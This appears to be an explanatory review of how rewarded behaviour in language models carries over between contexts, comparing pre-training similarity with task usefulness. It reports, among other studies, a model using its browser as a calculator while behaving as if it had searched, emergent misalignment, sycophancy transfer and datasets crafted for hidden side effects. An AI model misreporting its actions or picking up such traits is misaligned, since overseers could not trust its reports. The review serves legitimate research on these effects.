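# How rewarded behaviour carries over between contexts in language models: pre-training similarity and task usefulness

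## What does it mean for a rewarded behaviour to carry over to another context?

Large language models learn part of their behaviour from reward. Developers let a model produce many answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. A behaviour rewarded on one kind of request often carries over to others, including some where it brings no benefit.

Two hypotheses could explain where a rewarded behaviour carries over. According to the similarity hypothesis, it spreads to contexts that resemble the one where it was rewarded, based on similarities the model learned from ordinary text during pre-training. The usefulness hypothesis is that it spreads to contexts where it helps with the task. These hypotheses often make the same predictions, because similar contexts tend to call for the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires some care with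 definitions.

### How a language model acquires its behaviour

Training usually runs in three stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes a very large body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue a recipe or a forum argument, but it does not consistently answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of outputs that the developers want it to reproduce, such as good replies to requests.

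In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from outputs it generates itself rather than from examples. A grader, which may be a person, another model, or a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, gives each output a number called the reward. The algorithm then makes higher-scoring outputs more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. A reinforced behaviour is a pattern of output that became more likely because outputs containing it earned reward.

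A model's context is everything it conditions on when it acts: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the available tools and all the earlier text. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each context. We write π(*b* | *c*) for the probability that behaviour *b* appears in context *c*. RL changes the policy by updating weights that the model uses in every context, so an update computed on one set of requests can shift probabilities on all the others.

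The base rate is how often the model shows a behaviour in a context before reward training begins. It matters because reward can act only on outputs the model produces. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) followed a model through SFT and then RL on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver builds a target number from a few given ones. After SFT, the model made fewer than one working tool call per attempt, and RL raised that to about one while accuracy improved. RL had little signal on problems where none of 16 sampled answers was correct.

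### Transfer, persistence and skill

Suppose developers give a model a web-search tool and train it on factual questions, where looking things up tends to produce the right answer and so the reward. The model then receives three requests from outside the training: a multiplication, a poem about autumn, and a question about an obscure nineteenth-century bridge engineer. Nobody rewards anything on these. If the model searched on 5% of sums before the training and searches on 30% of them afterwards, the difference of 25 percentage points is transfer, a change of behaviour in a context where no reward for it was on offer:

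*T*(*b*, *c*) = π_after(*b* | *c*) − π_before(*b* | *c*)

The 30% figure alone would not show that searching carried over, since the model may have searched on sums just as often before it was rewarded. Almost any further training changes a model's habits slightly, so a careful experiment also trains a second model for just as long with rewards that do not depend on searching.

Persistence, unlike carry-over, means that a behaviour continues in the same context after it stops earning extra reward. For example, a model might keep searching when given the same factual questions, even though the search tool now returns only empty pages or the grader now rewards answers from memory just as well. In a released model with fixed weights, some persistence is automatic because no further training can remove the habit. Persistence is more informative when training continues after the habit has stopped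 earning extra reward.

A model can also come to use a behaviour more than is helpful on the tasks being rewarded. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, through RL with tools and found that its tool-call turns per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8, which exceeded the study's estimate of the most calls a correct solution could reasonably need. This is evidence that reward can cause overuse, but not that the overuse transfers, because these were the kind of tasks the model was being rewarded on.

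Some training gains spread because they are gains in general ability. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified features, patterns of internal activity, that seemed to carry the benefits of RL from one task to another. It then tested them on two benchmarks that had not been used to select them, one of logical reasoning and one of everyday physics. Zeroing the features in the RL-trained models lowered performance on both benchmarks, and amplifying them in the base models, which had not gone through that RL, raised it. These results do little to show whether similarity or usefulness explains the spread, because a general skill is useful across reasoning tests and the tests also resemble one another. Separating the two explanations requires a behaviour like searching, which helps in some contexts and is pointless in others.

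### Three senses of pre-training similarity

"Similar" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they can come apart.

The simplest is frequency, meaning how often a context, or something close to it, occurred in the pre-training text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that a model's accuracy on a factual question rises with the number of related documents in its pre-training text, and that removing those documents before training lowers it. Frequency describes one context rather than a relation between two, but it is relevant to transfer because a model has had more chance to form stable associations around a familiar kind of request than around a rare one.

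Co-occurrence means that two traits appeared together in the pre-training text, so rewarding one might also strengthen the other. In ordinary text, writers who look things up also tend to give dates and cite sources, while writers of verse rarely do any of this. A model that absorbed those patterns might respond to a reward for searching by also citing more sources, even though no grader asked for citations.

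The remaining sense is closeness in the model's representations. The network turns each stretch of text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, and researchers measure how near two contexts are in that space. A multiplication and a question about a bridge engineer might be close by this measure, since both are short requests with one right answer. They are further apart by co-occurrence, because text about sums mentions calculators more than libraries.

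The senses of similarity are still connected. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how well a simple linear map could recover relations between terms, such as a musician and a band, from a model's internal activity. A regression on those measurements could estimate how often the terms had occurred, singly or together, in the training text, and a regression fitted on one model also worked on another. Representations therefore contain some information about frequency and co-occurrence, but the measures are not interchangeable, so an experiment that finds transfer between "similar" contexts has to say which one it used. It also has to measure similarity before looking at the transfer. Otherwise any two contexts that share a behaviour will count as similar, and no result could disprove the hypothesis.

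### Task usefulness

Task usefulness is how much a behaviour raises success or reward in the context where it appears. With *R* for that success or reward,

*U*(*b*, *c*) = E[*R* | *c*, with *b*] − E[*R* | *c*, without *b*]

where E stands for the average over many attempts. The experimenter has to switch the behaviour on and off. Comparing the occasions when a model happened to search with those when it did not would mislead, because a model may search more on hard questions and then fail more often for that reason.

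A stricter standard is whether the behaviour is necessary. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) counts a tool call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and uses another language model to judge this. A web search on a maths problem fails this test, however sensible the search terms. The paper also notes that when reward depends only on the final answer, as is usual in training, an unnecessary search does not lower the reward. The search's usefulness is then zero rather than negative, so the reward does not train the model to stop. *Spurious Tool Use* adds a penalty for each unnecessary call, which makes the usefulness of these calls negative.

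### The four cases

A context can be similar or dissimilar to the rewarded one, and the behaviour can be useful there or not, which gives four kinds of context. Illustrating them requires a second example alongside the autumn poem, which is a poem for a local official's retirement. The model has no information about the official's career, but a search would find it.

| Context | Like the rewarded questions? | Does searching help? | Similarity hypothesis | Usefulness hypothesis |
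|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure bridge engineer | Yes | Yes | More searching | More searching |
| Sum the model can already do | Yes, in form | No | More searching | No change |
| Poem for the retiring official | No | Yes | Little change | More searching |
| Poem about autumn | No | No | Little change | No change |

Only the sum and the official's poem can distinguish the two hypotheses. Extra searching in the engineer case fits both, as does its absence in the autumn poem, so a large study made up of such cases could find a strong pattern without showing which hypothesis is right. Pre-training similarity and task usefulness are also matters of degree, and both may affect transfer at once, so the aim is to estimate how much transfer changes with each while the other is held fixed.

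Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the similar-but-useless case in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They assembled 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable, and chose answerable questions that matched the unanswerable ones in length and in meaning, as measured by embeddings. For example, they matched an unanswerable question about how many eggs tigers lay with an answerable one about how many cubs a tiger bears. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the time with search, down from 54.7% without it. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while Kimi-K2 hardly changed.

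These figures fit the similarity hypothesis but do not establish it. Xie and colleagues compared models with and without a search tool, not models before and after a reward for searching, so they measured misplaced searching rather than transfer. Searching was also sometimes useful, because models declined more often when the retrieved pages indicated that a question had no answer. Nor do the figures separate similarity from usefulness. Most questions that look like these do have answers, so a model might search because their similarity to answerable questions is its best available evidence that searching will help. An arithmetic problem that the model reliably gets right unaided is a cleaner test, since little about it suggests that searching would help.

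Something like the sum has occurred in practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking" at OpenAI, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Without a comparison of accuracy with and without the tool, this case could belong in either the "similar but useless" row or the "similar and useful" row, because a browser that returns the right product is of some use on a multiplication.

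If the model writes the official's poem without searching, the poem may be too unlike the rewarded questions, or the model may have failed to detect that it lacks a fact. An experimenter can separate these explanations by asking the model whether it knows the official's career. If it answers that it does not, and still writes the poem without looking anything up, dissimilarity is the more likely explanation.

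### Where the question comes from

Psychologists first studied this in animals. *Searching for nothing* describes an experiment by Jenkins and Harrison in which pigeons learned to respond to a 1000-Hz tone for food. When the birds heard other tones, they responded at a high rate near 1000 Hz and less as the pitch moved further away. Psychologists call this curve a generalisation gradient. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that it has the same exponential form across species and kinds of stimulus, if we measure the distance between stimuli as the learner perceives it rather than in physical units.

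Responses don't always weaken as cases become less like the trained one. In *Is Generalization General?*, Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026) taught people to give different responses to two shades of grey and then showed them eight. People who go by resemblance should respond most strongly around the shade they learned, while those who have inferred a rule, such as "the darker ones", should respond most strongly to the darkest shade, which they have never seen. Both patterns occur, sometimes within a single experimental condition. The parallel with language models is inexact, but a model that had learned to search whenever it lacks a fact would similarly search for the official's poem, even though a poem bears little resemblance to a quiz question.

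There is some evidence that language models tend to generalise by similarity. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people could extend a pattern from grammatical form alone, whereas the models, to the extent that they generalised beyond their training data, relied on similarity of meaning. The experiment tested language rather than reward, so it supports the similarity hypothesis only indirectly.

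In AI safety, the question owes much to *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, where Alex Turner then worked, describes his and Quintin Pope's central idea that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that reinforcement has built up and particular contexts activate. For example, someone who enjoys a friend's smile becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend.

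Turner's essay in the series, "Reward is not the optimization target", applies this to machines. If a robot receives reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the computations active just before the reward concern rubbish and bins, and the update strengthens those computations. This process doesn't require the robot to acquire reward as a goal. One objection is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, training that selects for reaching the goal also selects for reaching red things.

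*when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection to this claim, which is that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The dispute is partly about which algorithms the claim covers. Turner's case is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions already taken, and it is weaker for systems that plan by searching for the highest-scoring future. Turner has also withdrawn one supporting argument, that an agent early in training has no notion of reward for the training to strengthen. Language models already have that notion from pre-training when RL begins, so they could still learn reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they expect a grader to reward them.

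The essay also gives a reason to expect pre-training to determine how far a reward spreads. Turner suggested that learners generalise most easily using concepts they already have. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general. A learner without that category would have to learn about each animal separately.

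## Why does a reward given in one context change behaviour in another?

Rewarding a behaviour in one context changes behaviour in another because the model uses the same weights in both. For a single small update, a formula approximates the size of this side effect. The result depends on how similar the two contexts are inside the model, but not on whether the behaviour helps in the second context.

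### Following one update into a second context

Context *x* is the question about the bridge engineer. The model samples an output *y*, which is a web search followed by an answer, and a grader scores it. Context *x′* is a multiplication problem that isn't in the training, and the model might respond with an output *y′*, which is a web search for the result. How much does training on the score for *y* change the probability of *y′*?

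Write θ for the model's weights. For any output, the gradient ∇log π(*y* | *x*) is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of the output's probability rises as that weight increases. A policy-gradient method moves the weights along this list:

Δθ = η · *A* · ∇log π(*y* | *x*)

Here η is the step size, a small positive number that the developers choose. *A* is the advantage, the amount by which the output's reward exceeds a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts. The update makes *y* more likely in *x* when *A* is positive and less likely when *A* is negative.

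The changed weights are still in place when the model meets *x′*. For a small change, the effect on log π(*y′* | *x′*) is close to a sum over all the weights, in which each term multiplies the change in one weight by the sensitivity of *y′* to that weight. Putting Δθ into that sum gives

Δ log π(*y′* | *x′*) ≈ η · *A* · ⟨∇log π(*y′* | *x′*), ∇log π(*y* | *x*)⟩

The angle brackets mark an inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the weight changes that favour *y* in *x* mostly favour *y′* in *x′* too, and negative when they mostly make *y′* less likely there. It is zero when the two outputs depend on separate weights, or when the positive and negative terms cancel. If the lists are treated as vectors, the inner product equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a small cosine can still produce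 noticeable transfer if both outputs are very sensitive to the weights.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed this kind of analysis for language models and used it to suggest why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived a version for reinforcement learning and interpreted the matrix of inner products, called the neural tangent kernel, as a measure of similarity induced by the model. The measure is symmetric, so training on either of two examples has, to first order, the same effect on the other, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves.

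Real training adds up many such terms. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, scores each output against others drawn for the same prompt, so the advantages within a group sum to zero. If every output for a question includes a search, that group does not reinforce searching itself, whatever the scores. Searching becomes more likely only when outputs that search tend to score better than those that don't, and this contrast between better and worse outputs carries over to *x′*.

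### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not include the reward for *y′* in *x′*, since the advantage comes entirely from *x*. If searching is pointless for the sum and essential for the retiring official's poem, but the two inner products are equal, one update on the engineer question will shift the log-probability of searching equally in both. Usefulness in *x′* has a direct effect only if *x′* is included in training, because the model's attempts there then earn their own advantages. The gradient for *y′* in *x′* also has a cosine of 1 with itself, so direct reward will usually outweigh the effect of updates in other contexts.

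Usefulness can still affect transfer through the inner product, so this does not settle the matter in favour of the similarity hypothesis. Suppose pre-training gave the model an internal signal that a fact is missing, and the decision to search depends on that signal. The gradients for searching would then overlap much more between the engineer question and the official's poem, which both involve a missing fact, than between either of them and the sum. Transfer would follow usefulness, but only because the similarity measured by the inner product already tracked it. The formula rules out a direct effect of unrewarded usefulness. Experiments are needed to determine whether the inner product tracks usefulness, surface form or something else.

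Transfer between contexts depends on shared weights. A policy stored as a lookup table has none, because each context has its own row. The row holds a number for every possible output, and a fixed rule turns these numbers into probabilities. An update in *x* changes only the row for *x*. The gradients for two different contexts therefore have no non-zero entries in common, so their inner product is exactly zero and nothing transfers, however alike the contexts look to a person.

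Outputs in the same row of a lookup table do affect one another. Geodesic, an alignment research group, analysed a policy with a single row and found that each output's number rises in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage. Common outputs therefore gain faster than equally good rare ones, which is relevant to whether reinforcement learning creates behaviours or selects among existing ones. A lookup table would learn nothing about a question it had never seen. A language model can answer new questions after training because it shares weights across contexts, and for the same reason it can also search where searching is pointless.

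### Equal shifts, unequal results

Even when updates push a behaviour equally in two contexts, the visible change can differ greatly because the base rates differ. A convenient scale for measuring the push is log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), where *p* is the probability of the behaviour. For rare behaviours, log-odds change by almost exactly as much as log-probability. Suppose many updates together raise the log-odds of searching by ln 3, about 1.1, in every context, which triples the odds. The numbers in the table are invented.

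| Context | Searches before | Searches after | Extra searches per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 50% | 75% | 250,000 |
| Sum | 1% | 2.9% | about 19,400 |
| Poem about autumn | 0.01% | 0.03% | about 200 |

For the sum, odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3/102. For the poem, odds of 1 to 9,999 become 3 to 9,999. Searching becomes about three times as common in both, but the absolute rise is nearly a hundred times larger on sums. An evaluation with 1,000 autumn poems would probably find no searches before or after the training. Researchers might conclude that searching had spread to sums but not to poems because poems are less similar, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount in both. Users would likewise first notice a habit, such as the goblin references in OpenAI's models, in contexts where it was already fairly common. A fair test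 of the similarity hypothesis therefore has to measure base rates and compare shifts in log-odds as well as in percentage points.

Data from fine-tuned models fit this picture fairly well. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, such as do-it-yourself advice. When plotted on a probit scale, which stretches very small and very large probabilities much as log-odds do, the rates inside and outside the training domain lay close to a straight line for all 14 pairs of domains in their main comparison. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved models along the line but hardly changed its slope.

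The first-order formula would produce this pattern, because the step size multiplies the shift in both domains equally. The slope would then reflect the ratio of the inner product outside the training domain to the inner product inside it, with a slope of 1 meaning an equal shift in both. Slopes were close to 1 for sycophancy and often well below 1 for unsafe advice. Slopes did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only a few layers. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. This also makes sense if an update can act only through the part of the inner product that the trained layers contribute.

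This evidence is limited because the training was supervised fine-tuning, without any reward. The line was also less reliable for a model left out of the fit, explaining a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice.

### Why pre-training largely sets the similarity

A gradient depends on the model's weights at the time of the update. When reinforcement learning begins, those weights come almost entirely from pre-training, so pre-training has largely determined which contexts share computations. These initial similarities remain a good guide to how behaviour carries over only if later training leaves them mostly intact.

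Several measurements suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, science, logic and coding. The overall size of the weight changes averaged about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* found that RL preserved most of the base model's internal features and added few new ones, while SFT created many and erased others.

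Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested the assumption behind the formula more directly, over an entire training run instead of one update. They replaced RL-trained reasoning models with a linear approximation, which is the pre-trained model plus the first-order effect of the whole change in weights. The approximation was often close to the trained model. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had earlier found in experiments on 14 language tasks that supervised fine-tuning often behaves similarly when the task is framed as filling in a missing word.

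Part of this inherited similarity barely distinguishes between contexts. One component of the kernel that Tomihari derives depends only on how closely the model's final representations of the two contexts point in the same direction, and it favours the rewarded token whatever the second context is about. Representations of different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, which is high for supposedly unrelated text. Rewarding a particular word could therefore make it slightly more likely in almost any context. A second component, which depends on how the representations respond to changes in the weights, distinguishes better between contexts.

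If pre-training sets the similarities, researchers should be able to predict transfer before further training starts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour. They took 822 chatbot prompts and measured how far each lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal activity. After fine-tuning on material such as bad medical advice or insecure code, prompts closer to that centre drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the models before fine-tuning.

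This result strongly supports the similarity hypothesis, with some qualifications. The training was again supervised. The correlations come from groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so they look stronger than they would for single prompts. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious reply. Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same training content as code rather than as advice reduced misalignment by about half on average, so similarity of format matters as well as similarity of topic.

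People are poor judges of this kind of similarity. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour in ways human readers do not expect. The search produced 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours. Frontier models predicted the side effects better than people did. An experimenter therefore cannot rely on reading the data alone to decide which contexts are similar. The total doesn't show how often ordinary data has surprising side effects, because the search selected for them.

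### An early test with planted features

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, asked what a model relies on when two features of its prompts predict the reward equally well. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue film reviews, using PPO, a policy-gradient method. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt contained a target feature and negative text if it did not, regardless of a second, spurious feature. In one task, the target was a high rating out of ten and the spurious feature was the word "review". At first, every training prompt contained both features or neither, so the model could earn full reward by using either one. Test prompts then separated the two, for example by pairing a low rating with the word "review".

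Before the RL, the researchers measured how easily each feature could be extracted from the model's representations. They trained a small classifier to detect the feature and calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help, with fewer bits meaning easier extraction. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the more reward the model tended to earn on the prompts that separated them. When the target was hard to extract, the model tended to follow the spurious feature and lose reward.

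The two features were equally useful during training, so usefulness cannot explain the model's choice between them. That choice then determined where the rewarded writing style appeared, including on prompts where it was the wrong style. The similarity hypothesis predicts this. But usefulness determined the choice when Cruz and colleagues added training prompts that contained only the spurious feature, so that following it reduced the reward. The share of these prompts needed for good performance on them rose from zero for the easiest targets to 1%, 5% and finally 50% as the target became harder to extract. In the 50% case, the target was an even number of spaces near the start of the prompt.

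The study planted one pair of features at a time in small models and discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task. The benefit of the added evidence was also mixed on prompts with the target feature alone, and no such prompts appeared in training.

Later work has manipulated pre-training directly and examined the internals of much larger models. Nguyen and colleagues pre-trained a classifier of handwritten digits with some classes common and others rare, then applied GRPO. The more unequal the pre-training data, the more steps the classifier needed to learn the rare classes from reward. Classifying digits is very different from modelling language, but the experimenters controlled the cause instead of inferring it from a correlation.

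In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied misleading cues in multiple-choice questions, such as a user saying the answer is probably B when it is not. In most of the models they tested, four kinds of cue worked largely through the same few attention heads, components that move information from one part of the text to another. These heads were already present after pre-training. The researchers then compared models before and after a final RL stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The effect of the cues grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, even though following a wrong hint lowers accuracy. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose RL stage changed the weights very little.

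Gupta and colleagues' results also qualify the claim that pre-training sets the similarities. In chat format, a base model rarely followed cues, partly because it rarely answered correctly. After SFT on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, it followed cues at least as often as a fully fine-tuned model. The heads existed before SFT, but this small amount of training changed the contexts in which they operated. Since RL normally follows SFT, transfer depends on the similarities in the fine-tuned model, which can differ from those in the pre-trained model.

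### How well gradient similarity predicts transfer

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the formula on a behaviour that the reward did not refer to. Two small models were trained with GRPO to write lists of invented words or numbers, which a judge model scored. The judge was usually a copy of the same model, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, such as elephants. The lists could not contain the animal's name. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal, so comparing the two isolated the effect of the preference.

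Seventeen of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair showed a statistically established shift towards the judge's animal, even though the training never rewarded a preference between animals. The shift was small, typically a few per cent in the relative likelihood of the two animal names, and it rarely changed the model's sampled answers. The transfer disappeared in the two combinations where Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges. With judges from another model family, transfer was too weak to establish in any combination, apparently because those judges preferred different lists, which did not push the student towards the animal.

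The formula gave the right direction of change in 59 of 60 short intervals when Kim and Choi recalculated the gradients at saved points during training and used the actual weight changes. Gradients from the start of training did not predict how individual runs would end, because the similarity between writing lists and preferring an animal shifted as the model changed, sometimes reversing within 80 updates.

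The optimiser was another source of error. Most training uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients, so the model does not move exactly along the gradient. The preference between animals moved only about a fifth as much as the plain formula predicts. Many RL recipes also penalise the model for drifting from its starting policy. This penalty applies on the training prompts, so it limits transfer to other contexts only indirectly, and it did not prevent transfer in this experiment.

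Studies that compare whole tasks give less clear-cut results. Zhu and colleagues found that RL on different subjects changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with cosines of around 0.00001, compared with 0.1 or more for SFT. They attribute part of this to the zero-sum advantages in GRPO, which cancel any direction shared by all attempts at a prompt. Training on one subject still raised accuracy on the others by an average of 2.3 percentage points, with most of the gain on the science test, although on a simple reading of the formula there should have been almost no transfer.

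One reason is that the formula compares a weight change with the gradient of a particular output, whereas the cosine compares two weight changes. The result also depends on how the comparison is measured. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) looked only at weights that training in both domains had changed, compressed the changes to 256 numbers and found modest positive cosines, which were higher between reasoning subjects than between reasoning subjects and instruction-following. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports frequent conflicts between the gradients for chat and maths, which varied considerably across the network. A near-zero figure for the whole model can therefore hide strong agreement in some layers and strong conflict in others.

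In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) describe a case where the first-order account fails. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with RL on coding, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score reached 66.5 after the maths stage and fell to 57.7 by the end, even though the gradients for maths and question answering stayed close to perpendicular when the model trained on all four subjects together.

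Ding and colleagues' explanation involves curvature. Once a model has trained on maths until it stops improving, the first-order term is close to zero, so small steps in any direction barely change its performance. Performance can still fall steeply as the steps accumulate. Later training then does damage that the inner product of gradients doesn't reveal. Along the directions they identified as most exposed, the curvature for maths was four to seven times that of comparable random directions. A short return to maths training brought the score back to 66.0.

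## Does reinforcement learning create behaviours or select among those the model already has?

Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing behaviours more frequent rather than creating new ones, although it can also bring out rare responses and combine skills that the model had only used separately. This matters for transfer because an existing behaviour is already associated with others, so rewarding one part of a pattern may strengthen the rest of it in contexts where no reward is given. A newly created behaviour would have fewer such associations.

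### A model as a mixture of policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a blend of several policies, each with its own habits in every context:

π_w(*y* | *x*) = Σ *w_i* π_i(*y* | *x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the output, and *w_i* is the weight of component π_i, meaning the share of the time the model acts as that component. The weights add up to 1. In the idealised version, training changes the weights but not the components.

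Suppose a model is an equal mixture of two components. The "researcher" searches the web on 90% of factual questions and 20% of sums. The "reciter" searches on 10% of factual questions and never on sums. The model therefore searches on 50% of factual questions and 10% of sums. If searching earns more reward on factual questions, training on those questions shifts weight towards the researcher. Once the researcher has all the weight, the model searches on 90% of factual questions and 20% of sums, double the original rate for sums, although the training included no sums and searching doesn't help with them. If the reciter had searched on sums and the researcher had not, the same training would have made those searches rarer.

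To describe how the weights change, Barzdukas and colleagues give each component a score η_i, with *w_i* proportional to e^η_i, and let training follow the gradient of the average reward. Each score then changes at the rate

dη_i/d*t* = *w_i* (*r_i* − *R̄*)

where *r_i* is the component's expected reward on the training prompts and *R̄* is the average for the whole mixture. Components that earn more than the average gain, and the others lose. The factor *w_i* also makes rare components slow to change, like rare outputs in a lookup table.

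The researchers prove two results, assuming that the components do not all earn the same reward. The first, which they call concentration, is that the weight of every component that earns less than the maximum tends to zero. The second, amplification, is that if two components tie for the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio between their weights keeps growing.

Amplification follows from a change of variable. Let *v_i* = e^(−η_i), so that a component's weight is inversely proportional to its *v*. Training lowers *v* by the same amount for any two components that tie for the maximum. If their values start at 2 and 3, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 2. After both values fall by 1, the ratio is 2 to 1. So if two habits earn equal reward, the one that was more common before training becomes even more common relative to the other. The proof does not establish whether it eventually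 displaces the other completely.

The model also gives a compact expression for transfer. If training uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, the weights follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, d*w_i*/d*t* = *w_i* (*r_i* − *R̄*). The probability of behaviour *b* in an untrained context *c′* then changes at the rate

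Σ *w_i* (*r_i* − *R̄*) π_i(*b* | *c′*)

This is the covariance, across components, between the reward a component earns in training and how often it shows *b* in *c′*. Transfer is positive if the components that earn more reward in training also tend to show *b* more often in *c′*. Like the first-order formula, the covariance does not include the usefulness of *b* in *c′*. It is a precise version of similarity as co-occurrence, because it depends on which habits occur together.

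### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a real model that behaves like such a mixture. They took 375 multiple-choice science questions and labelled each one once with "Distribution: A" and once with "Distribution: B". For every labelled question, they wrote a response from "Alice" and another from "Bob". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the speaker's name, so the active component is visible. After SFT on these 1,500 examples, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

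The researchers then applied RL to 480 questions, all with label A. They rewarded the model only for correct answers, not for the name at the start.

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
| Bob | Refuses | Answers correctly |
| Model's accuracy before RL | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model's accuracy after RL on A | 0.63 | 0 |

After RL, the model almost always responded as Alice, so it refused every question under label B, even though label A had the same questions. Training on B instead of A selected Bob and reduced accuracy on A to zero. The original Gemma model scored 65.1% on these questions, so RL mostly restored a skill it had before fine-tuning. Alice's share of the responses doubled, but accuracy on A did not, because the researchers scored only the model's most likely response, which exaggerates small imbalances in the mixture. In preliminary runs with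 random sampling, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

This result is hard to explain with the usefulness hypothesis, since a correct answer was worth as much under label B as under label A. It is equally hard to explain with any similarity hypothesis based on how alike the prompts look, because they differed by a single letter. The association between answering under A and refusing under B does predict the collapse.

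However, the fine-tuning planted that association. The experiment therefore shows that reward in one context can eliminate a useful behaviour in a nearly identical context, but not how often ordinary pre-training creates such associations.

The effect also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when reading-comprehension and science questions replaced the two artificial labels. In each case, accuracy on the untrained questions fell to zero. In another version, one component reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, instead of the two having different names. These components were less tightly bound, and training that selected the Chinese reasoner did not fully carry over. Under the other label, the model occasionally went back to English and sometimes answered correctly.

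A larger version had six labels and 20 components, each answering under three labels and refusing under the other three. RL on labels A, D and F selected the only component that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. Training on A alone would have left ten components tied for the maximum reward, and amplification would have favoured whichever was already most common. With years as labels, training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions raised accuracy on each year in turn but left it at zero for 2027.

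### Reweighting the base model

In an ordinary model, the components come mainly from pre-training. Can RL go beyond them? Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that it cannot. They analyse training that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the base policy *q*. The best possible policy under that objective is

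π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *q*(*y* | *x*) · e^(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β)

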